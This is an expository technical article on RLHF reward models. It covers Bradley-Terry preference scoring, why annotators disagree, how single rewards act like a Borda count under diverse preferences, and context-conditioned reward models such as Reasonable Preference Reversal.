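# Reward models that represent how preferences vary by context, culture and individual

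## How a reward model learns from choices between two responses

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained to predict which responses people prefer by giving each response a numerical score. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a language model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant that answers questions. Most people can choose between two responses, even though nobody can write a rule for what makes a good response to every question. The reward model generalizes from a limited number of these choices, so it can also score responses that no person has read.

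The usual reward model takes only the prompt and the response as input, so its score is the same for every person. Yet the better response often depends on the situation, the person asking and the society that person lives in. A conditioned reward model takes some of this information as an additional input, while other designs replace the single score with a spread of judgments. Both approaches modify the usual procedure but keep much of its mathematics.

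*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper that accompanies the Community Alignment dataset, illustrates the difficulty with a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people prefer a reply that affirms their religious faith and wishes them strength from it. Others prefer a secular reply, such as a reminder that healing takes time. Neither reply contains a mistake, but a single reward must still rank one above the other or score them equally.

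### From choices to a score

Two OpenAI papers describe the procedure in detail. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests. For the later project, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that the researchers used to fine-tune the language model GPT-3. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine candidate responses shown to them. A ranking of four yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each comparison records that someone preferred one of two responses to the same prompt, but not how strongly or why.

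The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The researchers remove the final layer, which produces words, and put in its place one that outputs a single number. To connect that number to the comparisons they need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate playing strengths, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

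P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the religious reply to the grieving user scores 2 and the secular reply scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose the religious reply 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

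Training runs this calculation backwards, from choices to scores. For each comparison, with y_w the response the person chose and y_l the one they rejected, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and the training algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. At scores of 2 and 1, a person who picks the religious reply adds a loss of 0.31, while one who picks the secular reply adds 1.31. Surprising choices therefore push harder on the scores. If the data held 100 choices between these two replies, 73 of them for the religious one, and nothing else constrained the scores, the average loss would be lowest at a difference of ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. The fitted gap reproduces the proportion of choices.

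Fang and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because scores on a line always put responses in a consistent order.

### From a score to a trained language model

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process can drift toward odd text that happens to score well. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximize is, on average,

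r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the language model being trained gives response y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's responses varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores.

The exact solution to this objective makes π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model gives the two replies to the grieving user equal probability and β is 1, the trained model favors the religious reply over the other by 73 to 27, the same ratio as the predicted choices. If β is 0.1, the ratio becomes e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so a moderate gap in scores can lead the model to give the same reply almost every time.

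*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that rearranges this solution so that β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] serves as the score. The method fits the language model to the pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The score still depends only on the prompt and response, so it is a single reward.

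The predicted choice, the loss and the trained language model depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to both replies' scores makes them 102 and 101, but the difference is still 1, the predicted probability of choosing the higher-scoring reply is still 73%, and the loss is unchanged. The trained language model does not change either, because adding a constant c multiplies the weight of every response by e^(c/β), and this factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues state both facts as lemmas, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. Developers therefore have to set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' written answers averaged zero.

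Two excellent replies can produce the same comparisons as two poor ones, so a score of 2 does not mean that a reply is good. The comparisons also give no reason to treat a 2 on one prompt as equal to a 2 on another.

### Why two people choose differently

Annotators, the people who compare the responses, may disagree because one of them made an error, such as a slip, a tired guess or a failure to read a whole response. They may also understand the request differently. "Loss" can mean a death, a divorce or the loss of a job, and the annotator usually did not write the message. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the user wanted, and they acknowledge that a contractor's guess could differ from what the user intended. The standard for judging responses can also be open to interpretation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human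 Feedback* (2022) describes mostly letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Finally, two annotators who read everything carefully and understand it the same way may prefer different responses because they hold different values.

Pairwise comparisons don't show why annotators disagree. Suppose 100 annotators compare a secular and a religious reply to a message about a "loss", and 70 choose the secular one. Perhaps all 100 prefer the secular reply, but 30 chose the other by mistake. They might instead all think that a religious reply suits a bereavement and a secular one suits a lost job, but 30 took "loss" to mean a death. Or perhaps everyone understood the message as being about a bereavement, and 30 are believers who would want to hear about their faith. In each case the training data contain the same 70 choices for the secular reply and 30 for the religious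 one, so the best-fitting score difference is ln(70/30), about 0.85 in favor of the secular reply. The reason for the split is part of the hidden context, which is anything that affected a person's choice but is not given to the reward model.

One standard derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each response has a fixed score plus a random disturbance, drawn anew for each choice. Under this assumption, everyone shares the same taste, and the 30 dissenters chose differently only because of noise.

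More data could separate the cases. If the same people chose again a week later, a partly different 30 would slip, while the believers would mostly repeat their choice. Adding "my mother died on Monday" to the message would end a disagreement about what the loss was, but not one about faith. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose tests of this kind, such as repeating an item in several sessions, wording equivalent items differently and randomizing the order of responses. They also show that repetition can miss differences in how people interpret a word. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, even if a colleague takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Finding that difference requires several items per concept and a record of who answered what.

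These causes of disagreement call for different remedies. Inconsistent choices call for more labels or fewer careless annotators, and divergent readings call for better instructions. Only a difference in values is a reason to build a reward model that treats people differently. Developers also cannot count on errors to average out. In tests on two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

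### How often annotators agree

When two people choose between two responses, published studies typically find that they agree a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another on 73% of summary comparisons, and that hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77%. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors who supplied their training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Expertise and time do not obviously increase agreement. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, experts in the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work. They spent an average of over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. The tasks in these studies differ too much for the numbers to show a trend.

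*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) gives a rough idea of how much of the remaining disagreement is error. Ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Two people with identical tastes, each as changeable as these ten, would also agree with each other only about 68% of the time, so an agreement rate near 70% doesn't prove that people's values differ. The sample is very small, though, and the task differed from usual annotation because participants judged replies to their own queries, and half of those replies were written with personal information about them.

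Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreement between annotators comes from individual taste and not from mistakes. They studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses, and found opposed preferences in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then labeled samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Response length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. An underspecified request contributed in 20% and 22%, and errors in a response, which one annotator may miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%.

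These findings are compatible. Someone can have a real but mild preference for short answers and may still choose the longer one next week. But researchers assigned the causes afterward, without asking the annotators again, so we can't tell from the percentages how stable the preferences were. Little of the list resembles the dispute over faith. Apart from disagreements about refusals and safety, most of it concerns length, format and style.

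Some datasets show much higher agreement because their makers removed the disputed judgments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. With the disputed cases included, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured 0.39 for the earlier HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref. Such filtering removes both careless judgments and disagreements that reflect different values.

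Preference labels also depend on who the annotators are. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalyzed MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each pair on a five-point scale. The two experts gave different judgments on 50.1% of pairs, though this rate can't be compared with those above because the scale allows ties and degrees of preference. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six language models in the same order because these reversals canceled out in the averages, but a reward model trains on the individual labels.

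### Three kinds of pluralism

If some of the disagreement reflects values, how an AI system should handle it is still an open question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims.

Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of acceptable political opinion, means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. A reply to the grieving user might mention that some people find comfort in prayer and others in time and company. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor decision produces false balance. A single reward could encourage such replies if the people comparing responses prefer those that cover several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model with RLHF to give them.

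A system with steerable pluralism can adopt a requested perspective, for example by answering in religious terms for a user who wants that and in secular terms for one who does not. Conditioned reward models are well suited to this because they can take the perspective as an input when computing the score. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalized reward models under steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues warn that developers must choose which perspectives to allow, and that defining groups broadly risks stereotyping.

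Distributional pluralism means reproducing the spread of views in a population. If 30% of people would give a certain answer, the model gives it 30% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey but poorly suited to consoling someone, because the model picks its reply at random and a believer would receive the secular one most of the time. A reward model can help achieve distributional pluralism if it represents the spread of judgments, but the training step must preserve that spread too. In the two-reply example above, the language model matches the proportion of choices when β is 1, and at any smaller value it gives the more popular reply more often than people chose it.

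## What a single score does when people disagree

Suppose 70 annotators choose the secular reply to the grieving user and 30 believers choose the religious one. Training a single reward on these choices combines their preferences using an old voting method, even if the developers never picked one. This method takes little account of how much a choice matters to the person making it.

### Hidden context

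*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) mathematically describes hidden context, the influences on a choice that are missing from the reward model's input. In the paper, u(a, z) is the utility of response a, meaning how good it is, when the hidden context is z. For the grieving user's message, z might record whether the annotator is religious. An annotator with context z chooses the response with the higher utility, or picks at random if the two are equal. Because the data do not include z, even unlimited comparisons reveal only p(a, b), the proportion of choices across the whole population that favor a over b.

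Besides the annotator's identity, z can include random noise and how attentive the annotator is. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that an even split can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way few annotators notice.

The standard that annotators apply can also be hidden from the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model could infer the standard from the prompts, because most prompts in the harmlessness half tried to provoke bad behavior. To hide the standard, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

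They tested the resulting reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one in 52.4% of pairs. Training only on harmlessness cut this to 3.7%, but that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. It blended the two standards because nothing in its input showed which one to use.

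### Why training amounts to a Borda count

Take one prompt and a finite set of responses. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate,

BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all responses b,

where a response counts as tying with itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training gives a a higher score than b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b). They assume that the data contain unlimited comparisons, that every pair of responses comes up equally often, and that training can give each response whatever score fits best. A small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best-fitting set of scores exists, does not change the result.

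Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest possible loss, no small change to any score can help, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) is zero. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this means that

the average of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all b = BC(a).

The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for a, and the right side is its win rate in the data. With the fitted scores held fixed, a response with score t has a predicted win rate f(t) against the whole set, and f(t) rises with t. Since BC(a) = f(r(a)) for every response a, a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score.

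The proof still works if some responses appear more often than others, as long as the Borda count gives more weight to frequent opponents. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's 1929 paper.

With two responses, the one that wins more than half the comparisons gets the higher score. With three or more, the scores must reproduce each response's overall win rate but may get individual pairs wrong.

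Developers depart from this ideal in ways that can make the outcome worse. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every response, so changing one score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank b above a even if every annotator prefers a. Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training, which makes the 70 to 30 split over the grief replies unanimous in the training data.

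### A minority with more at stake

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes a population with two types of people and a prompt with two replies. Both types value the first reply at 0.5. Type A, 90% of the population, values the second at 1, while Type B, the other 10%, finds it offensive and values it at −10. For example, in a largely religious population, the second reply might tell a grieving user that the loss was part of God's plan.

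Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own utilities. Type A people prefer the second reply by 0.5, so they choose it σ(0.5) = 62.2% of the time. Type B people prefer the first by 10.5 and choose the second only about 0.003% of the time. Across the population, the second reply wins

0.9 × 0.622 + 0.1 × 0.00003 ≈ 56%

of comparisons. The fitted score therefore favors it by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Yet the average utility of the first reply is 0.5, while that of the second is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. The single reward prefers the reply that is worse on average.

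The share of comparisons the second reply wins barely depends on how strongly type B objects to it. If type B valued the second reply at −4, the two replies would have the same average utility, and the second would win 56.1% of comparisons. At −100, it would still win 56.0%. With the original utilities, the second reply wins most comparisons if type A is more than about 80% of the population, but it has the higher average utility only if type A is more than about 95%.

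Reinforcement learning can then turn the small gap in scores into a large gap in how often the model gives each reply. If the starting model gives both replies equal probability and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the second reply about 92% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the more everyday example of an AI assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. The majority then has slightly less to read, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

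These examples treat average utility as the right standard, as Shirali and colleagues argue it is. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities leaves that person's choices unchanged, so a rule for combining people's utilities shouldn't depend on such constants. They show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average meets this requirement, and equal weights are the natural choice. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off person doesn't meet it, because adding 100 to that person's utilities could make someone else the worst off.

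The argument still requires a unit of utility to mean the same thing for everyone. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a unit measures how consistently someone chooses, but people can be very consistent about things that matter little to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Even a developer who wants average utility cannot recover it from one comparison per person, as *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes.

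### How a third reply can reverse the first two

In a second case from Shirali and colleagues, each type makes up half the population. With only the first two replies available, the second has the higher average utility and wins 50.2% of comparisons, so the single reward ranks them correctly. The researchers then add a third reply that neither type likes best.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
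| Utility for type A (50%) | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility for type B (50%) | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Win rate with two replies | 49.8% | 50.2% | – |
| Average win rate with three replies | 67.7% | 56.8% | 25.5% |

Everyone's preference between replies 1 and 2 is unchanged. Both types prefer reply 1 to reply 3, so reply 1 beats reply 3 in 86% of comparisons. Type A people prefer reply 3 to reply 2, so reply 2 beats reply 3 in only 63%. Reply 1 now has the higher average win rate, and training scores it about 0.32 above reply 2. (Shirali and colleagues give the Borda counts as 0.62 and 0.55 because they include each reply's tie with itself.) The fitted scores predict that reply 1 will beat reply 2 in 58% of comparisons, but it actually wins slightly less than half.

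The first two replies are nearly tied, but the same reversal can happen with wide margins, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Response a has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, response b has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and response c has a utility of 2 for everybody. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. Response a beats each of the others 60% of the time, but b beats c 90% of the time, which raises b's average win rate to 65%, above a's 60%. Training therefore ranks b first, even though most people prefer a to b and a has more than twice the average utility.

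The order can also depend on how often each reply appears among the candidates. Shirali and colleagues keep the first two replies from the table but suppose everyone values the third at 4. If the third reply makes up 2% of the candidates, the single reward favors reply 2, but at 4% it favors reply 1. Adding annotators would not fix this, because the developer decides which replies to compare.

To see how common such reversals might be, the researchers examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different political groups valued each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer could change for 136. The data are survey answers rather than chatbot replies, and the estimates rely on an assumed model of choice.

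Language models make the problem more likely because they often produce many versions of the same answer. If half of the candidate replies to the grieving user are paraphrases of one religious message, every other reply's score depends heavily on how it compares with that message. Halpern and colleagues report that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to such near-duplicates, and they describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. Rankings of whole AI models have a similar weakness. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that developers could raise a model's rank under Borda count by strategically choosing which models to nominate.

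Borda count also tends to favor compromises. Suppose a third of people strongly want a long summary, a third strongly want a short one, and the rest mildly prefer medium length. In Shirali and colleagues' version, the medium summary narrowly wins its comparisons, even though its average utility is 1 and the long and short ones each average 1.33. For the grieving user, training might similarly favor "I'm so sorry, I'm here to listen" over both the religious and the secular reply. Some people would find that tactful, but others, including people who wanted to hear about their faith, would find it bland.

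### Why annotators gain from misreporting

Under Borda count, an annotator can help a favorite reply by voting against its strongest rival, even in comparisons that do not include the favorite. Suppose 100 annotators compare every pair among a secular reply, a religious reply and a careless one. Fifty-one prefer the secular reply, 49 prefer the religious one, and all rank the careless one last. If everyone votes honestly, the secular reply gets 51 votes against the religious reply and 100 against the careless one, or 151 in total. The religious reply gets 49 + 100 = 149, so the secular reply comes first.

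If three believers vote for the careless reply over the secular one, the secular reply's total falls to 148 and the religious reply wins. Secular voters can do the same to the religious reply. If everyone on both sides votes this way, the secular reply gets 102 votes, the careless one 100 and the religious one 98. The careless reply, which all 100 people consider the worst, then finishes above the religious reply, which 49 of them consider the best.

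Annotators can also gain by exaggerating. In the 90/10 case, type A people prefer the second reply only slightly, so they choose it 62% of the time. If they always chose it, it would win 90% of comparisons, and its lead in score would grow from 0.24 to 2.2. Type B people cannot offset this by exaggerating too, because they already choose the first reply almost every time.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study whether better training methods would remove the incentive to answer dishonestly. They call a method strategyproof if honest answers are always an annotator's best option. Two existing methods designed for diverse preferences fail this test. With one of them, a single annotator can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost useless to the group by pretending to care greatly about a feature that matters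 to nobody.

Full protection can also greatly reduce average utility. With k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average. The proof uses a classic result in voting theory, that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues find that, under extra assumptions, taking the median of the annotators' estimated preferences is nearly strategyproof.

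These results concern incentives and worst cases, not how annotators behave. A contractor paid per comparison has little reason to manipulate the outcome and may not know which other responses are in the data. The risk of manipulation is greater when anyone can vote and organized groups care about the result.

### When a single reward is adequate

A single reward works well when people agree. If everyone ranks the responses the same way, Borda count gives that ranking too, at least when training can fit each score freely. Halpern and colleagues note that standard methods have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Believers and nonbelievers would agree about many replies to the grieving user. Both would reject one that mocks the user or changes the subject, and a single reward can train a language model to avoid such replies, but it can't help the model distinguish users who want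 to hear about faith from those who don't.

A reward model can make few errors even when people have opposed tastes. Shirali and colleagues trained one on choices by three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The model agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test comparisons. However, all three types cared only about length, so the result is weak evidence about disputes over values.

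Another defense of a single score is that many differences between annotators are noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fitted score ranks responses by average utility if the hidden context shifts each response's utility independently and with the same distribution, under a mild condition that rules out unusual distributions. An example is a tired annotator who misjudges every response by a random amount. With enough data, these mistakes average out.

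The disagreement about the grief replies does not fit the theorem's assumptions. Someone who likes the religious reply more than average will probably like the secular one less than average, so the two shifts are not independent. The shifts also have different distributions once other replies are available, because people disagree more about a religious reply than about "I'm so sorry". The single reward might still be higher for the reply with the higher average utility, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

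Methods for removing noise could make this worse. Some versions of the Bradley-Terry model estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one such version, CrowdBT, which gives less weight to inconsistent annotators. According to *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), CrowdBT effectively assumes that each choice follows either the true scores or their exact opposite. If most of the data compared religious with secular replies, the 30 believers would seem to be consistently wrong, and CrowdBT would discount their choices.

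A more general defense is that the Bradley-Terry model can fit data from people with different tastes. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that it fits exactly if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent, meaning that knowing which response someone chose reveals nothing about which one they rejected. A developer can ensure this, for example by drawing the chosen responses from a good model and the rejected ones from a bad model. The condition fails when someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

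Independence is sufficient for the Bradley-Terry model to hold, but the model strictly requires only that the odds multiply. If the odds of choosing a over b are 2 to 1, and the odds of choosing b over c are 3 to 1, then the odds of choosing a over c must be 6 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the odds don't multiply this way, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the observed choices, as measured by a standard distance between probabilities.

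The two grief replies pass this test automatically, because one score difference can match any single proportion. Adding a neutral reply makes the test harder. Suppose the 70 nonbelievers all rank the replies secular, neutral, religious, and the 30 believers rank them in reverse. The secular reply beats the neutral one 70% of the time, and the neutral one beats the religious one 70% of the time. Scores that match both results, each with odds of 7 to 3, predict that the secular reply will beat the religious one by 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. It actually wins 70% of the time, because the same 70 people prefer the more secular reply in all three comparisons. The closest fit predicts 64% for each comparison with the neutral reply and 76% for secular over religious.

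The mismatch is smaller when preferences are mild. If nonbelievers valued the three replies at 2, 1 and 0, believers valued them at 0, 1 and 2, and everyone chose with the usual Bradley-Terry noise, the model would imply 68% for the last comparison, but the true figure would be 65%.

Real data can come close to a Bradley-Terry model. Xing tested 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes took a circular form that no set of scores can represent, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. The votes combine many prompts and voters, so disagreements about particular prompts could cancel out.

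However, a single reward can fit the data closely and still be inadequate. A Bradley-Terry model fits the 90/10 case perfectly, with a score difference of 0.24, but gives the higher score to the reply with the lower average utility. It also fits the 70 to 30 split over the grief replies perfectly, but the fitted difference would be the same whether the secular reply mildly disappointed the 30 believers or deeply hurt them.

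## Preferences that depend on the situation

A reward model can avoid some of these errors if its input includes more of what affected the choice. The situation is a natural first addition, because people who choose differently may agree once they know who is asking and why.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) uses the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic value judgments. A judgment is basic if the person making it means it to hold in all circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. A choice between two options is non-basic if more information about the situation would reverse it.

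If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, one reply might discuss kidney function and drug interactions in technical terms, while another explains in plain words what to avoid and when to call a pharmacist. An annotator who pictures a layperson will probably choose the plain reply, but might switch after learning that the asker is a doctor. That preference is non-basic because it depends on who is asking. A preference between two answers to "How much should I tip?" is also non-basic, because a tip of about 20% is normal in American restaurants and unusual in Japanese ones. But a reply that invents a dose is worse for both the doctor and the layperson.

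Very few judgments count as basic if Sen's definition is taken literally. Someone writing an exam for medical students might even want a reply that gives a wrong dose. For a reward model, the practical question is how often a realistic situation would reverse the choice.

Missing information can also make people's values seem more different than they are. An atheist annotator might choose the secular reply to the grieving user but pick the religious one if told that the user is devout.

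Many requests leave out something relevant. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used three language models to identify which of 3,580 queries from five datasets needed more context. All three flagged the same 1,881, or 53%. One example is "Is coffee good for you?", where the answer may depend on whether the asker has high blood pressure. The researchers then gave evaluators invented follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Agreement rose by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points among human evaluators, and by 3 to 10 among language models. The human gain is modest, and part of it may have occurred because people also had to check each response against every answer before choosing.

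### Infer the context, then score

Pitis and colleagues divide the task into two steps. The model first infers the context from the prompt, and then scores each response given that context. Let z be a context, such as "the asker is a doctor". For two responses A and B, write d(z) for how much better A is than B in context z, and p(z) for the probability of that context given the prompt. On average, A is better than B by

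d = Σ p(z) d(z),

where Σ means a sum over all contexts. The model has only estimates, d̂(z) and p̂(z), so it predicts d̂ = Σ p̂(z) d̂(z). Adding and subtracting Σ p(z) d̂(z) splits the error in two:

d − d̂ = Σ p(z) [d(z) − d̂(z)] + Σ d̂(z) [p(z) − p̂(z)].

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, which gives the bound:

|d − d̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |d(z) − d̂(z)| + Σ |d̂(z)| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

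The first sum measures errors in scoring when the context is known, with more weight on common contexts. The second measures errors in inferring the context, with more weight on contexts where the model predicts a strong preference.

In the ibuprofen example, let A be the technical reply and B the plain one. Suppose A's score minus B's is +2 for doctors and −1 for laypeople, and 20% of askers are doctors. The true average difference is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4, so the plain reply is better on average. A model that scores both contexts perfectly but estimates the share of doctors at 50% gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = +0.5, and ranks the technical reply first. The error of 0.9 comes entirely from context inference and equals the second sum in the bound, 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3. Any estimate above one third reverses the correct ranking.

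A single reward has the same problem, because the annotators then have to guess who is asking. If half of them picture a doctor and half a layperson, and each chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the technical reply wins 57% of comparisons and the fitted difference is +0.30. The annotators' wrong guesses about who is asking become part of the reward model, where nobody can see or correct them.

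Even with the right proportion, a model that correctly computes −0.4 still ranks the plain reply first for every doctor, though the true difference for doctors is +2. To help doctors, both the reward model and the language model need information about whether a particular asker is a doctor. If only the reward model has it, reinforcement learning averages the scores over all askers and favors the plain reply. That average is at least the average utility rather than a Borda count, provided that a unit of score means the same in each context.

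The bound can greatly overstate the harm from a wrong guess. If the technical reply were better by 2 for everybody, misjudging the proportion of doctors would cause no error, but the bound would still allow an error of 1.2. The bound also doesn't prove that inferring a context is easier than predicting a choice directly. Pitis and colleagues point out that a context could specify which response is better, which makes scoring trivial and leaves all the difficulty in inferring the context. They conjecture that useful contexts are less specific than that, so that one description settles many choices.

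### Data in which the preference reverses

The approach works only if reward models use the context. A model can score well on most preference data without using it, because the better response is usually better in any likely situation. Pitis and colleagues therefore built Reasonable Preference Reversal, a dataset in which the preferred response in each pair flips when the context changes.

They started with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two responses, so that each criterion favored a different response. Both responses had to be good, and the criteria could not be direct opposites, such as brevity and detail. After a filtering step, GPT-4 Turbo turned each criterion into a scenario that implied it without stating it, and a second filter removed the failures. For example, one prompt was for an essay on why pineapple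 belongs on pizza. In one scenario, a student in a nutrition class needs the response with historical and nutritional facts, and in the other, a student in a business competition needs the one about the restaurant industry.

The dataset has 10,167 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, each with two contexts, for a total of over 20,000 items. A model that ignores the context cannot score above 50%, because each response is preferred in one context and rejected in the other. The researchers also judged 100 criteria items and 100 scenario items without seeing the labels, and agreed with the labels on 97% of the criteria items and 95% of the scenario items.

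They trained an existing reward model with 7 billion parameters on a mix of these data and ordinary comparisons. The table gives the percentage of test choices each model predicted correctly.

| | No context | Criterion given | Scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model before this training | 51 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The same model after training | 51 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 52 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
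| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

Models could already use a stated criterion fairly well, so training helped most when they had to work out what a scenario implied. Scores were near-perfect partly because Pitis and colleagues accepted easy items when building the dataset to avoid ambiguous ones. On another synthetic dataset, where the contexts are system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a language model), training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

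A cruder test shows how strongly a reward model's general standard of quality can override the context. The researchers added an instruction to rate poor responses higher. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the original model still gave the higher score to the response people had preferred in 65% of comparisons. Training reduced this to 52%, but the figure would be well below 50% for a model that followed the instruction.

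Pitis and colleagues also tested whether a single context could cover many prompts. GPT-4 Turbo played five users with different written profiles and labeled the test set as each of them. It then wrote a new profile from a sample of one user's choices, and the trained reward model used that profile to predict the rest. Average accuracy was 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 70% from eight, 76% from 32, and 80% with the original profile. The profile inferred from 32 choices therefore gave about 85% of the improvement that the original profile gave.

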